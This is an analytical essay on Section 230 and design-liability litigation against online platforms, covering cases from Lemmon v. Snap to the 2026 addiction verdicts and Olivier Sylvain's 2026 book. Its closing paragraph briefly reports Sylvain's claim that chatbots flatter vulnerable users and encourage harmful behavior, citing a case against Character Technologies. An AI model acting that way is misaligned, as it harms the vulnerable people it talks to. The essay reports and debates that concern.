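*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was much closer to the staircase. Snapchat, an app for sending disappearing photos and videos, offered a Speed Filter that displayed the user's speed over an image. Some users believed that the app would reward them with a trophy for passing 100 miles per hour. The plaintiffs alleged that Snap knew this and did nothing effective to discourage them. A car carrying several young men ran off the road at 113 miles per hour and hit a tree, shortly after one of them used the filter. Parents of the dead sued for negligent design.

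Snap argued that the suit sought to punish it for publishing user-created content, namely the recorded speed. The trial court agreed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The parents claimed that the filter and the reward system together encouraged dangerous driving, and this claim did not depend on what any message contained or whether anyone received it. Calling the filter a neutral tool therefore did not help Snap. The ruling allowed the parents to try to prove negligence, but it did not hold Snap liable.

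Snap could have removed the filter without looking at users' photographs, and it did remove it in 2021. The Ninth Circuit has since made the need to monitor content central to its test. As restated in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the test is that Section 230(c)(1) bars a claim if the underlying duty would require the company to monitor other people's content or face liability. The claim in *Lemmon* easily survives this test, but Section 230 would bar most of the claims in *Herrick*.

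Sylvain welcomed *Lemmon* as a sign that judges were looking harder at what companies do. He grouped it with rulings that required home-rental sites to follow city registration rules and rulings that treated Amazon as the seller of goods supplied by outside merchants. In those cases too, the company's duty arose from a transaction, not from the words in a listing.

### Moderation claims in another form

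One objection is that lawyers can recast almost any complaint about moderation as a complaint about design. For example, they can describe a company's failure to remove a post as a failure to build an adequate system for removing posts. If that were enough to avoid Section 230, little would remain of the protection Congress gave services like Prodigy.

The Ninth Circuit took this view in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). A fifteen-year-old boy in Canada joined the app by claiming to be an adult, and said that four men he met through it raped him within four days. He sued for defective design, citing *Lemmon*. The court said his claims would require Grindr to keep adults and children from matching and communicating, which it could not do without monitoring what users supplied. Snap's duty in *Lemmon*, by contrast, did not involve supervising messages. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

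The reply is sound for much of what Herrick asked, but it fits the boy's case less well. Grindr could check ages at registration without reading any messages, but a user's stated age is itself information from a user, and the Fifth Circuit had already rejected a similar theory in *Doe v. MySpace*. The monitoring test is easy to apply to a speedometer or a libel, but its result is much less clear for precautions that control who may join.

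### Cases that end before discovery

Sylvain objects both to how courts decide these cases and to how early they do it. Most judges resolve Section 230 disputes on a motion to dismiss, although nothing in the statute expressly tells them to. Companies usually keep the workings of their systems secret, so Sylvain thinks an early dismissal deprives the public of a chance to learn about them, even where the company would have won in the end.

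*Herrick* partly supports Sylvain. Discovery could have settled whether Grindr was still tracking Herrick, and if it was, the Second Circuit's answer about location would have been wrong. But discovery would not have changed the nature of Herrick's other demands. If the law does not require a company to remove a profile, evidence of how it failed to remove one will not help the plaintiff. The case for discovery is strongest where a disputed fact determines whether the immunity applies.

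In 2021 Sylvain proposed that Congress deny online services immunity to the extent that their designs produce results that consumer-protection or civil-rights laws forbid. At a minimum, he wrote, the law should be more skeptical of companies that know their systems are causing harm and can stop it. He would judge targeted advertising by its results because software can infer a person's race or sex from innocuous facts, such as tastes in food. Two years after Facebook's 2019 settlement, journalists and researchers still found age and sex disparities in who saw its ads. Under his proposal, a company in that position could not invoke Section 230 before discovery had shown how it delivered the ads.

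This proposal is clearer than his 2018 test, which depended on whether users knowingly benefited from a company's use of their data. It suits discriminatory advertising cases, where a statute already defines the forbidden result. It would help plaintiffs in the design cases less. Herrick brought consumer-protection claims, but they failed for reasons unrelated to Section 230. Greer's mother sued for wrongful death, which is neither a consumer-protection nor a civil-rights claim.

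The minimum version would help Herrick more, since Grindr had received about 100 reports and could have disabled the profiles. It would also bring back liability on notice, which Wilkinson warned in *Zeran* would lead companies to remove whatever drew a complaint. Sylvain points to a milder model, a Senate bill that would give services four days to take down material after learning that a court had found it unlawful. Under the bill, a false accuser would first have to persuade a judge. Herrick did obtain a court order, but it was temporary and issued before Grindr had been heard.

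### The verdicts of March 2026

Nine years after Herrick sued, juries began holding social media companies liable for how they built their products. Bond's (2026) NPR report, *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era*, opens with his case.

On March 25 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their services. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health (Fortune, 2026). After deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jurors concluded that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. They awarded $3 million in compensation, and then punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok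 and Snap had settled before the trial.

Her lawyers had focused on design to get past Section 230, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The companies responded that social media has not been scientifically proven to cause mental illness and that children's emotional troubles have many causes. A New Mexico jury found against Meta in the same week.

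In *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Sylvain about his book and reports that he regards the verdicts as a positive development in line with his own thinking. Sylvain also cited the two cases in an interview with the podcast network TWiT, where he argued that a company should face consequences if it knows of illegal or harmful activity and fails to act. He would keep protection for small and volunteer projects.

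These are separate ideas, however, and the verdicts help claims about design features more than claims like Herrick's. A company can switch off a feature such as autoplay without inspecting any video, so a claim about autoplay resembles *Lemmon*. Herrick wanted a duty to act on reports about users, and a jury's finding about addictive design does not establish one. Jury verdicts also do not bind other courts on what Section 230 means.

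### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 10, 2026

The federal courts have gathered thousands of similar suits before one judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Individuals, school districts and states accuse Meta and other companies of encouraging addiction, failing to verify ages and deliberately amplifying harmful content. Gonzalez Rogers let many of the claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred claims over several features because they involved publishing users' content. She called the statute "a fairly significant limitation" on the states' and school districts' cases.

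Meta appealed at once. A company that loses a motion to dismiss must ordinarily wait for a final judgment before appealing, except for a few rulings that a later appeal could not fix. For example, a government official with immunity from suit has a right not to stand trial, and winning an appeal after the trial would not restore it. Meta argued that Section 230 confers the same kind of right.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta relied on a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read this as an ordinary statement that federal law overrides state law. She noted that Congress had been explicit when it wanted to grant immunity from suit, as in an antitrust statute that gives certain defendants a right not to bear the cost of discovery and trial. The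 Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have squarely decided the question, reached the same result in 2016.

The ruling dismayed defenders of the immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, writes that it makes it harder for services of every size to end suits over user speech early. Her organization, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), calls the result absurd and contrary to the court's own earlier rulings. Nguyen conceded that the court had sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit", including in *Lemmon*, but said the court had never considered whether a company could appeal immediately. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) describes the ruling as one of a series of decisions that have weakened the law over three or four years.

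The critics are right that a company may have to pay for discovery and a trial before an appeals court can correct a judge's mistaken denial of its motion. A small service might settle to avoid that expense. The trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but Gonzalez Rogers had refused to do so in the individual plaintiffs' cases. The ruling addresses only part of Sylvain's complaint. It lets plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss go on to discovery without waiting for an appeal, but judges can still grant those motions on Section 230 grounds before discovery begins, as Caproni did in Herrick's case.

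The panel did not decide whether any of the design claims against Meta were valid. It also denied Meta's request to postpone the first federal trial, in a case brought by four states, because it had no jurisdiction over the appeal. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that opening arguments were due in Oakland on August 18.

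## Gonzalez, Taamneh and algorithmic recommendation

Algorithmic recommendation is a service's automated choice of which content, people or groups to show a particular user. Its whole function is to choose among users' posts, so it is harder to separate from those posts than a speedometer or an autoplay button is. Sylvain thinks it is often more than publishing. Most appeals courts have ruled otherwise, though several of the judges have said they think the precedents are wrong.

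### Force v. Facebook

The plaintiffs in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and relatives of the dead, sued under US antiterrorism law. They alleged that Hamas had used Facebook to encourage the attacks, and that Facebook's software had helped by suggesting Hamas content and Hamas supporters to users likely to be interested.

The Second Circuit ruled 2–1 for Facebook. Judge Christopher Droney reasoned for the majority that arranging other people's writing always connects writers with readers, as when newspaper editors choose what goes on the front page. Facebook tailors the arrangement to each user and draws on far more information, but Droney thought it would make no sense for publishers to lose protection by becoming good at publishing. He also found that Facebook had not materially contributed to anything unlawful, because its software did not alter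 the posts and matched them to users by the same criteria regardless of subject.

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on Facebook's friend and page suggestions for two reasons, which Sylvain endorses in his 2021 essay. First, when Facebook suggests a friend or a page, it gives its own opinion that the user will like it. Second, friend suggestions create connections between people, with consequences outside the site. Katzmann imagined an acquaintance who reads everything you and another author have written, decides that you would get along, and phones you with her contact details. You might call the acquaintance a matchmaker, but not the publisher of her books.

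The comparison is persuasive for friend suggestions but weaker for posts and videos, because someone who hands you a book is distributing it, whatever else he is telling you. The harm also depends on the user's content. The opinion that a user might like a Hamas page is Facebook's own, but the same opinion about a gardening page would be harmless. Katzmann drew his answer from the home-rental cases, in which courts had held that a company is not immune merely because the claim would not exist without a user's content.

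Sylvain calls Katzmann's dissent "an important inflection point" because judges began to look harder at how a service's design causes harm. His evidence is *Lemmon* and two separate opinions in the Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez* case. He was right that judges' opinions had changed, but the results had changed less, since Katzmann was outvoted and the winning claim in *Lemmon* did not involve recommendations.

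### Gonzalez in the Ninth Circuit

Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, was one of 130 people killed by the terrorist group ISIS in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, alleging that YouTube had carried ISIS videos and recommended them to users.

In June 2021 a divided panel held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. Judge Morgan Christen's majority opinion treated the recommendations much like search results, because YouTube's software responded to what users had watched and handled ISIS videos as it handled any others. Claims that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS fell outside Section 230 but failed for other reasons. The majority added that Congress "may well decide that more regulation is needed."

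Judge Marsha Berzon joined the majority only because earlier decisions, including *Dyroff*, bound her. She would otherwise have held that targeted recommendations are not publishing, and she urged the full court to reconsider. Judge Ronald Gould dissented in part, relying on Katzmann. Google won even though two of the three judges thought Section 230 should not cover recommendations. In January 2022, the full court declined to rehear the case (*Gonzalez v. Google*, 9th Cir. 2022), with Gould dissenting again.

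Sylvain commented on this ruling in November 2021, before the Supreme Court took the case. He cites it in footnotes for two different points: that courts were becoming more attentive to design, and that they shield companies "no matter how heinous the material is". Both citations are fair, because the separate opinions support the first point and the outcome supports the second.

### What the Supreme Court settled

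The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* and a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on May 18, 2023. *Taamneh* concerned an ISIS gunman's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The lower courts had not ruled on Section 230 in that case, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the complaint described a violation of antiterrorism law.

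A 2016 statute allows suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, Congress named a 1983 decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*, as the framework for such claims. The court in that case held a woman liable for a murder that a burglar committed during a break-in; she had kept his accounts and helped sell what he stole.

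In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in someone else's wrong, and that the companies had not participated in this way. The Court faulted the Ninth Circuit for focusing on how valuable the services were to ISIS instead of asking whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack.

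The families argued that recommending ISIS content went beyond passive help. Thomas replied that the algorithms were "merely part of that infrastructure", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*. All content passed through them, and they matched ISIS videos with users as they matched everything else. He compared the companies to phone providers, which do not abet a drug deal just because their conference-call feature made it easier. Thomas also said that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the services illegally, as Lennett (2023) notes in *The Supreme Court Finds Terrorism Cases Against Twitter and Google Lacking*.

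*Taamneh* settled that a company does not aid and abet a terrorist attack merely by running a general-purpose recommendation system that it knows terrorists use. It did not decide whether recommendation is publishing under Section 230. It also did not decide when a company might be negligent in designing a feed, because negligence does not require culpable participation in another person's crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed the decision's limits in a short concurrence.

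Thomas's description of the companies' relationship with users and content as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" is open to question. Lawfare objects that the opinion never mentions that the companies remove lawful but offensive posts and the people who write them. It adds that employees of Facebook or YouTube might not recognize their workplaces in his description. Since 2018, Sylvain has attacked the view that such companies are passive intermediaries.

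The Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023) is a three-page unsigned opinion. The family had conceded that its aiding-and-abetting allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*, so its complaint appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief". The Court declined to address Section 230, leaving open whether it protects recommendations. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the complaint in light of *Taamneh*. Lennett suggests that the protection may have narrowed slightly because the Court did not disturb the ruling on shared advertising revenue. That inference is too strong, since nobody had asked the Court to review that ruling.

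John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge concluded that plaintiffs need a plausible legal claim even if Section 230 does not apply. This complicates Sylvain's complaint that the statute keeps cases from reaching discovery, because the claims in *Taamneh* also ended before discovery, for reasons unrelated to Section 230.

Sylvain has said little in public about the two decisions. He was working at the FTC when the Court took the cases. He spoke about recommendations at a congressional briefing in July 2024 and in a long podcast interview in June 2026, but did not discuss the cases either time. The Knight First Amendment Institute, where he has been a fellow, filed briefs in both cases, but these represent the institute's views, not his.

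### The case for protecting recommendations

A service with a billion posts can't show them all at once, so it has to put some first. Defenders of Section 230 immunity conclude that ranking is inseparable from publishing at this scale, and that immunity for carrying a post is worth very little if the company is liable for placing it near the top.

Sylvain accepts much of the premise. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 876 transcript* (2026), he says that "the Internet is comprised of algorithms" and doubts that anyone wants to read everything in reverse chronological order. He is not sure that companies should be liable for their recommendations in any given case, but he objects that Section 230 stopped courts from inquiring into that question. His position is more modest than Katzmann's and easier to defend, but defendants want to avoid the inquiry itself.

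Techdirt argues that a feed is a company's opinion of what a user wants to see, and that the First Amendment protects opinions, so a company sued over its feed would almost certainly win in the end. But winning might cost $5 million to $10 million, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for an early dismissal under Section 230. Leo Laporte, who hosts the TWiT podcast and runs a free social media server, told Sylvain that he would have to shut the server down if he lost the cheaper defense. Sylvain was sympathetic but pointed out that small services also have the First Amendment. Laporte replied that he would have to go to court to use it. Sylvain conceded that the risk would deter some services, but said he had a hunch that others would have found ways to build a business under stricter rules.

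### Moody and Anderson

The constitutional argument grew stronger in July 2024, but within two months it was used against the companies. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large services moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion said that a company engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and orders posts under its own content standards, as in Facebook's News Feed. But the Court sent both cases back for closer review of what the laws covered, and it did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behavior, without regard to the company's content standards.

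Sylvain discussed *Moody* days later at a briefing for congressional staff, recorded as the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *Tech Platforms and the 1st Amendment*. He read the decision narrowly, saying that the Court had considered Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage and left nearly everything else open, including how far the government may regulate companies' commercial conduct. An audience member from the think tank TechFreedom disagreed, arguing that telling a user "I think you will like this" is itself expressive. Katzmann had used the same observation to argue that Section 230 does not cover recommendations.

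The Third Circuit combined the two ideas in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which she had seen in a video TikTok recommended to her. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but the appeals court revived most of it. The court reasoned that a curated feed is the company's own expression, as *Moody* indicated, so it is not information provided by *another* content provider and Section 230(c)(1) does not cover it. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

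The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* connects this reasoning to Justice Samuel Alito's concurrence in *Moody*, which observed that those who exercise editorial discretion accept legal responsibility for what they edit. That is true of newspapers, but Congress passed Section 230 to change the rule for online services. An editor who prints a page of readers' letters is making a selection and also publishing other people's words, and *Anderson* does not adequately explain why doing the first would rule out the second. The trade groups SIIA and CCIA (2026) make a similar objection in a brief in *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York suit over the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. They argue that the First Amendment and Section 230 work together to protect editorial decisions, and that calling an algorithm a defective product does not avoid either protection.

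Since *Anderson*, a North Carolina judge citing *Moody* has rejected TikTok's First Amendment argument for dismissing the state's suit, the Harvard publication JOLT Digest reports. The judge thought that a reasonable person might see the feed as reflecting the user's choices and not the company's expression. TikTok had lost the early ruling in *Anderson* for the opposite reason, that its feed was its own speech. The two cases involve different claims, so these early rulings do not strictly contradict each other, but a company would struggle to plan around both.

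### Three reluctant judges

The Ninth Circuit has kept to its older view. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), members of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority driven from their homes in Myanmar, sued for at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's design had encouraged the violence against them.

Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated the plaintiffs' theory with two posts by one user, a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and an invented story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story attracts angry comments and shares, so the software shows it to more people, who react in turn. The user sees which post got attention and writes more like it. The plaintiffs said that Meta promoted whatever kept people on Facebook, because it made money from advertising. They did not claim that the company favored the message of such posts.

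This is close to Sylvain's account of the industry, and it failed. Nelson wrote that under the circuit's precedents "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even if the user did not ask for the content. The court also found no material contribution.

Yet all three judges thought those precedents read Section 230 too broadly. Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, again asked the full court to reconsider protection for recommendations. Nelson wrote separately that the court had strayed from the statute's original meaning and created an all-purpose shield. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticizes the concurrences for applying old common-law ideas about publishers to modern online services.

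The appeals courts now disagree, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question it avoided in *Gonzalez*. In March 2026, Senator Josh Hawley (2026) filed a brief in another Section 230 case then before the Court, *Doe v. Twitter*. That suit concerns child sexual abuse material, including how Twitter let people report it.

### The 2026 book

In *Reclaiming the Internet*, Sylvain puts much of the blame on Congress. In *How to Reclaim the Internet*, a Keen On podcast interview about the book, he says "The fatal error is ours," because legislators created a system that keeps regulation away. He told TWiT that courts share the responsibility and that the only other industry with similar protection is the gun industry, though he invited correction on the latter. Vaccine makers are a fair counterexample, since a 1986 law shields them from many injury suits. But Congress also set up a fund to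 compensate people injured by vaccines, which it never did for people harmed online.

Sylvain does not want to repeal Section 230. He still thinks, as he did in 2018, that courts might solve much of the problem without new legislation. But he told TWiT that he would also like liability to depend on knowledge, as it does in copyright law. For recommendations, the effect of such a rule would depend largely on what counts as knowledge. Meta surely knows that its software sometimes promotes unlawful posts. Under *Taamneh*, knowing that wrongdoers use a service is not enough to make a company liable for aiding and abetting. A new statute would have to specify whether a company must know about a particular post, a pattern of harm, or only the general risk.

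According to the host's summary of the Keen On interview, Sylvain's preferred remedies are product-safety rules like those for cars and toys, and limits on personal data. Data minimization would restrict how much information companies collect, and purpose limits would confine its use to what the consumer signed up for. At the 2024 briefing, Sylvain himself had described data protection as part of content moderation because it changes the commercial incentives behind targeting.

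These rules have an advantage over more litigation about immunity because a court could enforce them without deciding whether a feed is speech. Their effect on recommendations is less certain. People join TikTok largely to have it choose videos for them, so a purpose limit might still allow the company to use their viewing history to make those choices.

Sylvain sees the same haste in artificial intelligence. He told TWiT that companies are racing to release chatbots even though they know the programs can flatter vulnerable users and encourage harmful behavior. His example is *Garcia*, a Florida case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. TWiT's co-host Jeff Jarvis objected that a chatbot is a general-purpose machine, like a printing press, whose makers cannot foresee every use. Sylvain agreed that responsibility might sometimes lie with the user, or with a business that deploys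 another company's model, and said courts should decide case by case. Section 230 may protect chatbot companies less than it protected Facebook in *Force*, because the chatbot companies' own software writes the replies.
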